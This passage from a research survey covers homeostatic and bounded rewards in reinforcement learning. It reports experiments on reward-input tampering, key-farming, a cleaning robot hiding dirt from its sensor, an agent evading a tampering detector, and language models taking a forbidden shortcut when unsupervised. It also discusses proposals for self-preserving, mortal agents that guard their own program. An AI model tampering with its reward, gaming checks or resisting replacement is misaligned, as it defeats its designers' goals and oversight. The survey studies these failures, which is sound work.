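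Metoyer cites Pihlakas and Pyykkö's argument that bounded goals of this kind are safer to optimise because they reduce the incentive for extreme actions. Unlike an agent that seeks as much of something as possible, an agent with a setpoint has a reason to stop, and if it can overshoot, as with temperature, it also has a reason to avoid excess. When all its needs are close to their setpoints, it gains almost nothing by further effort. It also gains little by neglecting one need to perfect another.

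However, a bounded target does not by itself limit how hard an agent will work to secure it. Suppose the robot's battery is full, but it sees a 1% chance that someone will remove the dock and leave it flat for good, with a drive of 1. Preventing this would lower its expected drive by about 0.01. The robot will guard the dock if doing so adds less than that to its drive, but not if it adds more, so the bound does discourage large schemes. A designer might make all effort slightly unpleasant, but a capable agent could then write a copy of itself without the dislike of effort and leave the guarding to the copy. Defenders of bounded goals reply that a tireless copy could interfere with the original's other needs, so creating one could raise the original's drive. This helps only if the designer has included those needs.

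The cap also limits only the agent's gains. A battery can't be worse than flat, so the robot's drive never exceeds 1, but a variable without such a limit can produce an arbitrarily large drive. Someone who can push that variable far from its setpoint, or credibly threaten to, can make it dominate the agent's behaviour.

Keramati and Gutkin offer some evidence that a learner with homeostatic reward avoids extremes even before it knows that they are bad. Their simulated agent started 30 units from its setpoint and could move one unit up or down at each trial. Over a million trials, it never strayed more than 40 units from the setpoint. It moved at random at first, but usually turned back before going far, and by then it had learned that moving away from the setpoint brought a loss. Among 100,000 agents with 1,500 trials each, the greatest deviation was 61 units. The result relies on small steps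 that the agent can reverse, so a robot that can drive down a staircase would not get the same gradual warning.

A bounded goal may also fail to produce bounded behaviour. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave language models simple, long-running control tasks that required them to keep bounded goals in balance. The models failed systematically, in ways that resembled runaway maximisation, even though people often assume that language models are safer in this respect than agents trained by reinforcement learning because they were built to predict text.

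### When taste overstates nourishment

Animals also find ways to get homeostatic reward without meeting the need. One reason is that food takes time to digest, and the brain doesn't wait. In Keramati and Gutkin's theory, the animal estimates from taste and smell how much a mouthful will help, and gets its reward from the estimate:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ + K̂)

K̂ is the estimated effect of the food, while the body changes by the true effect K. An experiment with thirsty animals separated the two. For one group, pressing a key delivered water to the mouth, and for another it delivered the same amount directly to the stomach. Only the first group learned to press. Yet water satisfied thirst by either route, and animals stopped seeking it after the same total intake.

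The proof that maximising reward keeps an animal near its setpoint requires the animal's estimate of how much an outcome will reduce its drive to be right on average. Saccharin tastes nourishing but contains no calories, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals seek it because they overestimate this reduction.

An error of this kind also removes the cap. Suppose the robot computes its reward from the predicted benefit of docking, and a broken dock looks as if it will raise the battery from 0.6 to 0.9. Each visit earns 0.15, but the battery stays at 0.6, so the robot can collect the same reward again. At γ = 0.99, doing this at every step forever gives a return of 15, almost a hundred times the cap of 0.16. The terms no longer cancel, because the predicted drive after one visit differs from the actual drive before the next. A designer can avoid this by computing reward from the measured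 change, but this delays the reward and requires a reliable measurement.

Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by adding a term T for foods rich in fat, sugar or salt, whose appeal seems to persist after hunger has gone:

r = D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ + K) + T

With squared deviations and one need, adding T to the reward is equivalent to raising the setpoint by T/(2K). If a mouthful supplies one unit of energy (K = 1) and T is 10, the animal eats as if its setpoint were five units higher. In a simulation, agents that started 50 units below their energy setpoint ate ordinary food until they reached it. Agents offered a tastier food with the same energy content went past the setpoint and stayed above it. T is also not part of the sum that cancels, so the animal can collect it again with every mouthful.

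### Cocaine and a moving setpoint

In *Cocaine addiction as a homeostatic reinforcement learning disorder*, Keramati, Durand and colleagues (2017) extended the theory to a drug that affects both an internal variable and its setpoint. In their model, cocaine quickly raises the variable towards the setpoint, which makes the drug rewarding. They think the variable may reflect the effect of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, on cells in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. Each dose also raises the setpoint a little, and it falls back only slowly during abstinence.

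The quick effect resembles overwriting the robot's battery level, because the variable moves without the body receiving anything it lacked. The slow effect resembles reward-function tampering, because the setpoint is one of the numbers that define the reward. The slow effect also defeats the cap, because if the animal judges each dose by the setpoint at the time, the later rise in need never counts against the dose, and there is always more need to relieve.

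The model reproduces a well-known experiment on rats that could give themselves cocaine by pressing a lever. Rats with one hour of access a day kept their intake low and steady. Rats with six hours a day kept increasing their intake until it was 200% greater than the first group's. In the model, 23 hours without the drug are enough for the setpoint to recover from one hour of use, but 18 hours are not enough for it to recover from six. The simulated setpoint gradually rises once daily access exceeds about three hours.

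Keramati and colleagues also tested a prediction of their model on 21 rats. In earlier models, a rat takes another dose as soon as the drug's effect drops below the setpoint. In the new model, a rat keeps the effect as close to the setpoint as it can on average, so with large doses it waits until the effect is well below the setpoint. If the dose suddenly shrinks, the rat should then be far below the setpoint and press rapidly to catch up, which the earlier models don't predict. The researchers cut the dose from 1 milligram to 0.125 milligrams after an hour, and the first two intervals between doses were significantly shorter than the later, steady ones.

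Later work casts doubt on the moving setpoint. In *Incentive salience, not psychomotor sensitization or tolerance, drives escalation of cocaine self-administration*, Ramborger, Mosquera and colleagues (2026) studied a genetically varied stock of rats and attributed their rising cocaine intake to incentive salience, the pull that a drug and its cues exert on behaviour. A setpoint that rises with use is a form of tolerance, so this finding counts against the 2017 explanation. It may not be decisive, because the team used machine vision to track the rats' movements, and tolerance in a rat's movements could develop without a matching change in the variable the model describes.

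### Homeostatic agents in machine learning

In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the internal variables stayed fixed unless the agent acted, so an agent that reached its setpoint once could stay there by doing nothing. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues, 2021) lets the variables drift by themselves and makes time continuous. Its simulated agent has to keep finding resources and must rest when it becomes too tired. The agent learns how its body works along with its policy. Maximising reward is still equivalent to staying near the setpoint.

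Homeostatic reward can also teach skills that it does not directly reward. Yoshida and colleagues describe simulations in which agents learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to reach food. They see curiosity as a useful addition, since an agent that has found water must still explore to find food. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) argues that bodily variables still constrain an agent's behaviour when nothing new is left to discover, whereas curiosity does not.

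Learning is harder when an agent has several needs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022), agents moved around a grid in which each resource was concentrated in a different area. An agent that stayed where one resource was plentiful satisfied that need while its other needs grew. Agents built from separate modules did better than agents with a single learner for all needs.

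*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) considers an agent that minimises the expected size of its starting deviation plus the discounted sum of all later changes. A planning method that tracks the full distribution of possible returns, not just their average, can solve this problem when the number of steps is finite. With no final step, the method is guaranteed to work only for plain distance from the setpoint, not squared distance, and only in a variant where the drive grows over time.

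An agent must also know which need is most urgent. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, gave an agent hunger, thirst and a need for oxygen, any of which could kill it. To drink, it had to go under water, where its oxygen fell. The agent used active inference, a method related to the free-energy principle, rather than learning from a drive-reduction reward. It planned actions to bring about the observations it preferred and to gain information about its own state. It sensed its needs through noisy signals and survived, on average, 56% of a 120-step episode. Making food or water more attractive as the need for it grew raised this to 67%, though the difference could have been due to chance. Giving the agent more accurate information about its most urgent need raised survival to 83%, and both changes together raised it to 94%. Across 72 further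 layouts, both changes helped on average. A homeostatic reward is likewise limited by how accurately the agent measures its own needs.

### Needs coupled to another agent's

A homeostatic agent has no reason to help another agent unless doing so serves its own needs. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) examined what would make such an agent help others. In their simplest test, two agents each have high or low energy, and high energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. Only one agent has food. It can eat the food to restore its own energy or pass it to its partner to restore the partner's. The episode ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

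The agent's drive is the surprise of its energy level, −ln p, where it expects high energy with a probability of 0.95 and low energy with a probability of 0.05. This gives drives of about 0.05 and 3.0. Yoshida and Man compared agents that cared only about their own energy with agents whose drive included their partner's:

D = D_self + 0.5 × D_partner

They also varied whether the agent could see its partner's energy level. Agents with the ordinary drive rarely passed food, even when they could see that their partner was low on energy. Agents with the coupled drive kept both themselves and their partner supplied. Those that couldn't see their partner's level passed food often, to be safe, while those that could passed it mainly when their partner needed it.

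Seeing a partner's energy level was not enough to make the agent pass food, because passing food carries a 10% risk that the agent's own energy will drop. This risk lowers its reward by about 0.29 on average, and nothing in the ordinary drive offsets the loss. With the coupled drive, restoring a partner from low to high energy adds half of 2.94, or about 1.47, to the agent's reward.

Yoshida and Man found the same pattern when the agents had to carry food along a corridor or around an open field. *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (2026) found it in an agent with a different design, in both a one-step task and a longer rescue task. An agent with access to its partner's state did not help unless that state also fed into the agent's self-regulation.

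In a more realistic version, the agent could not read its partner's energy directly and had to infer it from five numbers representing the partner's emotional expression. It learned how its own expression varied with its own energy, then used this to interpret its partner's. Because the reward depended on how the partner appeared, the agent would gain as much from making a hungry partner look well fed as from feeding it. In these simulations, however, the expression always followed from the partner's true energy, and the agent had no action that could change one without the other.

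## Testing whether a capped reward resists tampering

The return from a homeostatic reward can never exceed the agent's starting drive, even if the agent can reset its own needs. Metoyer tested whether this cap keeps a trained agent on its task.

### Two puzzles and a reset action

The agents worked in DoorKey, with its limit of 640 steps, and in KeyCorridor, a similar grid puzzle where they had 270 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. Both puzzles gave task reward only for success, and gave more for finishing faster.

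Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Every need started at 0.5 and grew by a fixed amount per step, up to a maximum of 1. Seeing a new view lowered the first need by 0.1, while picking something up or opening a door reduced the matching need to zero. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it began at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. The agent learned from the sum of the homeostatic reward and the task reward.

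Both puzzles include an action that normally does nothing. In the tampering runs, Metoyer made this action set all three needs to zero, which is a form of reward-input tampering. An agent that takes this action on its first step collects the whole 0.75 at once.

Metoyer used PPO, a policy-gradient method that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected and limits how far the policy can move in one update. PPO usually rescales its estimates of how much better or worse each action was within each small batch of experience, a step called advantage normalisation. Metoyer trained agents with and without advantage normalisation for two million steps each, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes at the end.

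| Puzzle | Growth of needs per step | Normalisation | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

In DoorKey, the reset cut the number of solved runs from 71 of 80 to 2 of 80.

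### The best policy still solves the puzzle

An agent that fails the puzzle gets no task reward, so its return can't exceed 0.75 whatever it does about its needs. To measure the return from solving a puzzle, Metoyer took 200 layouts of each puzzle, found the shortest solution to each by computer search, and replayed it with a reset at the start, both with and without a second reset just before the end. The better of these two plans returned at least 1.462 on every layout.

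A typical DoorKey layout takes 17 steps to solve. An agent that starts by resetting its needs gets 0.75 immediately and reaches the goal on step 18, when the discounted task reward is about 0.82. Its needs have hardly regrown by then, so its return is above 1.5. Solving the puzzle without any reset also exceeds the cap, with a return of at least 1.187 on every layout at the growth rates in the table.

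These calculations assume that the agent knows the whole layout, whereas the trained agents saw only a 7-by-7 window of squares. This probably matters little, because the 20 DoorKey agents trained with slow-growing needs, normalisation and no reset had the same narrow view and all solved the puzzle. They almost never used the idle action, so their policies should work just as well when that action resets the needs. A far better policy was therefore available to the agents that failed, but PPO did not find it.

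### What the agents did instead

Metoyer replayed the 80 DoorKey agents that had trained with the reset. Their typical return was about 0.7, less than half that of the best solutions, and nearly all of it came from relieving needs. Their average drive stayed below 0.05. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six, and they usually wandered until time ran out.

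Unlike Olds's rats with their lever, the agents did not spend most of their time using the reset. They used it on 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19% to 27% when needs grew quickly. An agent choosing at random among the seven actions would use it on 14% of steps. Otherwise the agents behaved almost at random. The entropy of their policies was between 1.84 and 1.94, and the maximum for seven actions is 1.95.

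Most of the agents that failed had never learned the task. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but ended up failing, only seven had partly learned the task before their performance declined.

Metoyer suggests, but has not tested, that near-random behaviour earns most of the reward the cap allows. A hand calculation supports this. A random agent first uses the reset after about six steps on average, which is worth about 0.7 after discounting. Better timing can add only 0.05. Reaching the goal would add far more, but a random agent rarely reaches it.

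The cap also limits only the net total. Suppose needs grow by 1/40 per step and the agent resets them every seven steps. Each need reaches 0.175, so a reset earns 3 × 0.175², or about 0.09. Over a full episode of about 91 resets, the agent gains roughly 8 and loses the same amount as its needs regrow. PPO must distinguish the occasional goal reward from these gains and losses. Normalisation may make this harder, because the frequent resets set the scale of each batch. Metoyer couldn't check this by switching normalisation off, since PPO then failed DoorKey even with task reward alone.

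With normalisation on, agents trained on task reward alone solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs. Adding the internal reward raised this to 20 of 20. Also adding the reset, which let agents satisfy the internal reward by themselves, lowered it to 1 of 20, fewer than without the internal reward.

The benefit without the reset seems to come mostly from the choice of needs, since picking up the key and opening the door are steps towards the goal. Agents learned about as fast whether or not their needs regrew. When Metoyer kept only the need for new views, agents solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs at a very slow growth rate and in none at a rate of 1/160. Agents given a simple bonus based on visit counts solved it in 17 of 20.

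### A price on each reset

Metoyer then subtracted a price from the agent's reward for every reset, in DoorKey with slow-growing needs and normalisation.

| Price per reset | Solved | Share of steps spent on resets | Typical episode length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

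Metoyer had expected the agents to keep tampering at a penalty of 0.1 per reset and to solve only about 3 of 20 runs. On a simplified grid, the best policy stops using the reset once the penalty exceeds 0.0114, but PPO had not followed the best policy before. The recovery may be due to how long needs must grow before a reset makes up for its penalty. If nothing else relieves them, this takes about 9 steps at a penalty of 0.01 and about 29 at 0.1. A random agent resets its needs every seven steps, so its resets roughly make up for the lower penalty but fall far short of the higher one, and that large loss gives it a clear signal to stop.

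Seven of the 20 agents trained with a penalty of 0.1 still used the reset at least once per episode on average, so an agent can learn the task without giving up tampering completely. A designer must also identify tampering before penalising it, and the agent that Uesato and colleagues trained against a tampering detector learned to evade the detector. In a puzzle with one known reset action, removing that action would be simpler.

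### Farming without the reset

Even without the reset, a DoorKey agent can farm by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. With normalisation on, the number of agents that ended up farming rose with the growth rate, from none of 20 at 1/160 to 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30.

Farming was a bad strategy by the agents' own reward, because it kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum. Metoyer replayed nine farmers trained at a growth rate of 1/20, and they averaged a return of −0.94. The highest return in any episode where a farmer failed the puzzle was −0.54.

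It isn't clear why the agents farmed. Metoyer had predicted that agents farm because they haven't yet found the goal, but starting them in the goal room early in training did not reduce farming; 10 of 20 farmed, compared with 9 of 20 otherwise. Normalisation played a part, since none of the 100 agents trained without it farmed. In KeyCorridor, many agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but nearly all had stopped by the end.

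The cap appeared to help. When Metoyer replaced the homeostatic reward with an uncapped, fixed bonus for every event, all 20 agents farmed even without normalisation. They picked up the key about 297 times per episode and earned an internal return of 77.

### How far to trust the results

Metoyer wrote down predictions before each round of experiments and grouped them into 23 hypotheses, of which 9 were not supported. The unsupported ones included a formula for when agents would farm and the prediction that farming would carry over to KeyCorridor. The measurements deserve more confidence than the explanations, because the collapse with the reset appeared in every setting tested and the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

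The comparison with the best policy came after the experiments, so it was not among the registered predictions. Others can repeat the calculation, but it covers only 200 sampled layouts per puzzle, with the internal reward at full weight.

Both puzzles are small, and PPO was the only learner. Metoyer changed almost none of its settings apart from normalisation. In particular, Metoyer did not test other values for the small bonus that PPO received for keeping its actions varied. The failing agents' actions were almost as varied as possible, so a smaller bonus might have given a different result. The reset was unusually easy to find because it was always available and, in the main experiments, carried no penalty. Because of a bug, agents got no reward for opening doors during their first episodes, and Metoyer could not determine how much this affected training.

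### Earlier tests with drugs and false readings

In most earlier experiments, the exploit earned at least as much as doing the task as intended, so an agent that used the exploit was doing what its reward encouraged. The simulator that stored rewards in movable blocks is an extreme case. Uesato and colleagues note that their standard agents' returns were roughly 300 times those of agents whose reward was out of reach, a gap too large for any task reward of ordinary size to close.

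*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a cleaning robot whose reward is the number of squares that look clean to a sensor, capped at 24. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and the sensor reading is the same either way. A hand-written policy that always covered dirt scored 24.0, and one that always used the bin scored 23.9. A deep Q-network trained on the sensor reached 23 without binning anything. The ceiling gave no protection here because binning dirt earned nothing more than covering it, whereas a DoorKey agent gets a separate task reward.

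Osei then penalised the robot for covering dirt and for ending an episode with dirt still on board. Dirt can leave the sensor's view only in these two ways or by reaching the bin, so the penalties apply to exactly the dirt that disappears from view without being binned. The retrained robot covered nothing and binned two of the four pieces of dirt. However, it also learned from 20 recorded episodes of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote these recordings and the robot's performance fell back towards that of the original, so the penalties alone were probably not enough. Osei used only one fixed layout.

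Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, added a "drug" to the video game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats and dies if it hits a wall or itself. The drug earns k times as much as an ordinary seed but makes the snake grow faster, which shortens the game. They derived a condition under which a Q-learning agent should become addicted:

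(k − 1)/γ > n² − L₀

n is the width of the grid and L₀ is the snake's starting length. With the experiment's values of n = 8, L₀ = 4 and γ = 0.9, the condition requires k to exceed 55. The strongest drug used had k = 6, so the experiment did not test the condition, although the paper describes this setting as meeting it. The agents ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant, so this is weak evidence of addiction.

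The whisky-and-gold task of Leike and colleagues is closer to Metoyer's. An agent can walk to a gold coin worth 50 and may drink whisky worth 5 on the way, but drinking it makes the agent act at random 90% of the time afterwards. Avoiding the whisky earns more reward, but a Q-learning agent drank it anyway because Q-learning tends not to account for later changes to the agent. A version with the SARSA update learned to avoid the whisky.

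Language models can also get stuck on a poor strategy. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the safety gridworlds into text and trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on them. In the task with an absent supervisor, the models took the forbidden shortcut before they found the safe route, and training then strengthened the shortcut, which also earns more reward. In another task, where the reward matches the designer's goal, an agent has to cross an island without falling into the water. Most models learned to walk into the water, because ending the episode early avoided the penalty for each further step. One training run of the largest model reached the goal reliably.

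Prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer memory of past steps and a bonus for varied output all failed to fix the problem, and a larger bonus made the models incoherent. These models committed too early to one strategy, while Metoyer's agents hardly committed to any, so the same remedy is unlikely to work for both.

### Language models and bounded quantities

In BioBlue, Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini four simple text tasks without training them further. Each model did ten runs of 100 steps. At every step, the model saw the full history of its actions and rewards and replied with one or two numbers.

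Both models mostly succeeded at the simplest homeostatic task, which was to keep a single quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. A model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but if the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for every unit of distance.

With two independent quantities, each with a target of 100, both models sometimes pushed one quantity far past its target. In the most extreme published example, GPT-4o mini began increasing the amount it added to the second quantity by 5 units at almost every step. On step 99 it added 325 units and earned 325 points, but the quantity was 10,984 above its target, which brought a penalty of about 110,000. In two other examples, the second quantity ended 227 and 131 above its target.

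Another task had no upper limits but rewarded balance between two stores, because each further unit in a store was worth less than the one before. The stores began at 110 and 120, and the model could divide up to ten units between them at each step. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first store from step 11 onwards and finished with 1,076 and 154. Balancing the stores would have left 615 in each. Telling the models that balance was necessary improved their performance but did not eliminate the failures.

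None of this behaviour earned more reward, so it was not reward hacking. Many runs went well for dozens of steps before they failed. Pihlakas and Kuriakose propose as one explanation that the models copy the pattern of their own recent actions, which would fit the steady increases of 5 units. The study shows that a bounded goal can produce runaway behaviour, but it gives examples rather than failure rates, and both models are small and well behind current ones.

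### Is a bounded reward a safe one?

Arguments for bounded rewards usually concern incentives, and Metoyer's calculations support them in the case of the best policy. A cap also lets a designer check the incentive before training, by comparing the most an agent can earn without doing the task with the least that a good solution earns. Without a cap, there may be no limit to what the agent can earn without doing the task. In DoorKey with the reset, an agent can earn at most 0.75 without doing the task, while a good solution earns at least 1.462.

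But a favourable comparison doesn't show that a learner will find the solution. A small, easily collected reward can keep it from learning a much more valuable task. Before relying on a bounded reward, a designer would have to train the actual learner with the exploit available and check whether it still learns the task. Giving the internal reward less weight would lower the cap and increase the advantage of solving the task, but Metoyer did not test whether this would get the agents with a free reset to solve it.

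## Making reward depend on survival and scarce resources

Penalising each reset brought Metoyer's agents back to their puzzle, but only because Metoyer knew which action was tampering. A limited energy supply can discourage tampering without anyone having to detect it. Every step uses energy, whether the agent is working or tampering, and an agent that never obtains more eventually stops. Several researchers have therefore proposed agents that can run out of energy, be harmed or die, and so have something to lose by neglecting the real world.

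### Machines that can come to harm

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They argue that an intelligent machine in an unpredictable world should have its own "meta-goal" of self-preservation, as living organisms do. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect that a robot able to sense threats to its existence would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour. Whether or not a machine can feel anything, the proposal is relevant here because it makes the machine's condition depend on its actions.

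*Need is All You Need* (2022) tested a small version of the idea on a neural network that classifies images. The objects the network classifies also change how fast it learns. The paper compares the network to a drinker who has to tell cups of coffee from cups of beer, and who must also take a drink now and then to stay at the right level of alertness. The network performed well when the researchers kept changing which label belonged to which kind of image. The experiment tested adaptability, and the network had no means of tampering.

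Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, turn vulnerability into a set of definitions for reinforcement learning:

- An agent is *sensitive* to a state of the world if that state can change its sensors, its policy or its means of acting.
- A *terminal state* is one in which the agent can no longer act and from which it cannot recover by itself. An agent that has to reckon with such states is *mortal*.
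- *Integrity* is the extent to which the agent avoids terminal states, and *health* is its chance of keeping its integrity over some period.
- *Vulnerability* is the extent to which the agent's sensitivity can damage its integrity.

Most trained agents are not mortal in this sense. When a DoorKey agent ran out of time, the puzzle restarted and the agent kept learning. But a cleaning robot with a flat battery has reached a terminal state, even though a person could carry it to the dock, because the robot itself can do nothing more.

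Christov-Moore and colleagues expect a mortal agent to benefit from seeking empowerment, the control its actions give it over what happens next. In a terminal state every action has the same result, so empowerment is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment and looks far enough ahead will therefore avoid death and situations that leave it few options. They argue that such an agent would need a good causal model of the world and would cope better with unfamiliar conditions. They propose a framework for studying this but report no experiments.

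### An energy budget

The following example uses made-up numbers. A robot starts with 20 units of energy and uses 1 unit every step. A step of foraging brings in 4 units. Only tampering gives reward, at 1 per step. The robot stops for good when its energy runs out. The table shows its total undiscounted reward over 100 steps.

| Plan | Foraging steps | Tampering steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
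| Tamper immediately | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Forage, then tamper | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Forage throughout | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The second plan is the best possible. The robot needs 100 units to run for 100 steps. It already has 20, and it must forage for 20 steps to get the other 80. Scarcity has given the robot a reason to look after itself, but the robot still spends four-fifths of its time tampering.

Over a longer run, the starting energy hardly matters. If a foraging step brings in y units, the robot has to forage for 1/y of the time and can tamper for the rest. It forages a quarter of the time at y = 4 and 80% of the time at y = 1.25. A designer can reduce the time available for tampering by making energy scarcer, but a robot that needs nearly all its time to stay alive has little reserve when something goes wrong.

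Whether the robot cleans depends on what counts as foraging. If it forages by parking on its dock, it charges for 20 steps, tampers for 80 and never cleans. If the dock supplies power only in exchange for clean rooms, it spends the 20 steps cleaning. This version is useful, though the robot still cleans only as much as it needs to survive. It also requires a check that a room is clean before the dock supplies power, and the robot can try to pass the check without cleaning. Osei's robot, which hid dirt under a rug from a sensor, would have got its power that way too. The designer then has to ground the check at the dock instead of the reward.

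The energy must also be hard to fake. A software agent's energy is often a number that another program reads to decide when to stop the agent. If the agent can overwrite that number with a large one in a single step, it can spend its remaining steps tampering with its reward and never forage. A robot's battery is harder to fake, because changing a number in memory doesn't charge it. The robot may still charge itself from a source the designer didn't intend, such as a wall socket in the corridor.

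The budget also has little influence on a short-sighted agent. At γ = 0.9, tampering for the first 20 steps is worth about 8.8, and everything after that is worth at most 1.2, so the robot loses little by running out of energy. At γ = 0.99, the first 20 steps are worth 18.2 and the rest up to 81.8. Shortening the agent's horizon to discourage elaborate tampering therefore also weakens its incentive to stay alive.

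### A proposed world of hungry predators

Belikov proposes an energy budget as a remedy for "camping on a toy", the habit of staying at a dial or other device that keeps supplying internal reward. The agents would be predators, each with a store of energy e:

eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − c(aₜ) + foodₜ, kept between 0 and e_max

Here c(aₜ) is the energy cost of the action. Catching prey adds energy but brings no reward. The agent has a reason to eat because hunger makes its actions weaker and less predictable:

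effective action = m(e) × intended action + σ(e) × random noise

Belikov suggests setting m to the energy level e, with a minimum, and σ to −ln(e/e_max), with a maximum. To see how this would affect an agent rewarded for empowerment, suppose e_max is 1, the average squared size of the intended actions is 1, and neither limit applies. By the standard formula for a noisy channel, an action can then carry ½ log₂(1 + m²/σ²) bits of information.

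| Energy | Strength m | Noise σ | Information per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 3.1 bits |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.30 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.001 bits |

By the time an agent turning a dial is half starved, it has lost about nine-tenths of the control that made the dial rewarding. This gives it a reason to hunt earlier, and the designer doesn't have to identify the dial as a toy.

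The remedy could backfire with other internal rewards. If an agent earns reward for prediction error, its unsteady movements when hungry may make the next observation harder to predict, so hunger could raise its reward.

Belikov has not tested the proposal. The planned tests include a controllable toy, a noisy television and prey that evades capture. An agent might chase prey only because it is interesting to watch, so Belikov would also run versions in which energy has no effect on actions or the food stays still. The measurements would include the time spent on toys and the energy level at which an agent sets off towards prey.

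The proposal is not designed to prevent tampering, though an agent that falsified its energy reading would gain nothing because its movements would still be weak and unsteady. The formulas don't include death. Energy stops falling at zero, and an agent with no energy can still act a little. If that agent could set its own reward, it could starve and still collect the maximum forever.

### Rewards selected by survival

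An agent can't learn from its own death, so it needs signals that warn it beforehand. Evolution has given animals many such signals, which Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, calls "vicarious selectors", a term from the psychologist Donald Campbell. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. The taste immediately stops behaviour that natural selection would otherwise remove by eliminating the animal.

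David Ackley and Michael Littman let evolution produce such signals in a computer simulation, which they described in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their creatures lived on a grid with food and predators, and could reproduce if they did well. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One network turned what the creature sensed into a number E for how good the situation was, and this network stayed fixed for life. The other chose the creature's actions and learned from the change in that number:

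r = E(oₜ₊₁) − E(oₜ)

This reward evolved without a designer, because creatures that evaluated their situation well were more likely to survive long enough to reproduce and pass on their networks. Populations that both evolved and learned tended to survive longer than those that did only one. The approach resembles Singh, Lewis and Barto's search for the reward that leads to the fittest life, but they calculated fitness, while here it depended only on which creatures survived and reproduced.

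Selection could also remove an inherited tendency to tamper. In the illustration, suppose the robot can build a copy of itself for 50 units of energy. A robot that starts with 20 units and forages for all 100 steps collects 400 and uses 100, which leaves 320, enough for six copies. A robot that forages for 20 steps and tampers for 80 has no energy to spare for copies. After some generations tamperers would become rare, even though tampering didn't shorten their lives.

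However, selection can only act on the kinds of tampering that earlier generations could use. Heylighen points out that evolved signals are imperfect too, since an animal may eat a sweet fruit that turns out to be poisonous. Evolution removes such mistakes only when they recur, and this takes generations. The surviving robots would also be good at making copies of themselves, which is not what the designer wanted. To select for cleaning, the designer would have to let robots reproduce only if their floors were clean, and would again need a check that the robots couldn't fool.

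### The mortal reward seeker

Ring and Orseau examine mortality in a second version of their model of ideal agents. The agent's program is now stored inside the environment, which can read and overwrite it, and an imaginary, infinitely fast computer runs whatever program it finds there. For the agent, dying means that another program replaces its own. They define a survival agent, whose only aim is to keep its original program c₀ in place:

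uₜ = 1 if cₜ = c₀, and 0 otherwise

They compare it with a reward seeker that has a delusion box, the imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. Their argument covers a simplified case in which the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program, which always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. In this case, the reward seeker can still see everything that happens in the environment, including the true reward.

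- As long as its own program runs, an optimal reward seeker sets the box to show a reward of 1, so it gets 1 at every step.
- After a replacement, the box shows 0 at every step.

The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original program is in place, and so is the survival agent's utility. Since both agents look equally far ahead, their best behaviour is the same. The reward seeker still tampers constantly despite being mortal, and it devotes the rest of its abilities to keeping its program intact, so it does useful work only if its survival requires that work. The robot in the illustration likewise foraged just enough to go on tampering.

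The equivalence applies to agents that already know their environment. Ring and Orseau think it reasonable to expect learning agents to come to behave similarly, but they don't prove it.

Their other agents respond to mortality in different ways. The goal seeker has to blind itself to fake its goal, so it might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating. The prediction seeker faces a harder choice, because gathering the information about the world that it needs to stay alive leads to wrong predictions. The knowledge seeker also protects its program but doesn't turn into a survival agent, because staying intact doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything new.

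A pure survival agent may also stop exploring. Ring and Orseau imagine an environment with two actions. Action 1 is harmless, while action 0 deletes the agent's program for one step and then restores it. Action 1 already gives the agent the highest possible utility, so once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later becomes harmless, the agent won't find out. Similarly, a robot that once lost power in a certain corridor might avoid it forever, even if someone has since installed a second dock there.

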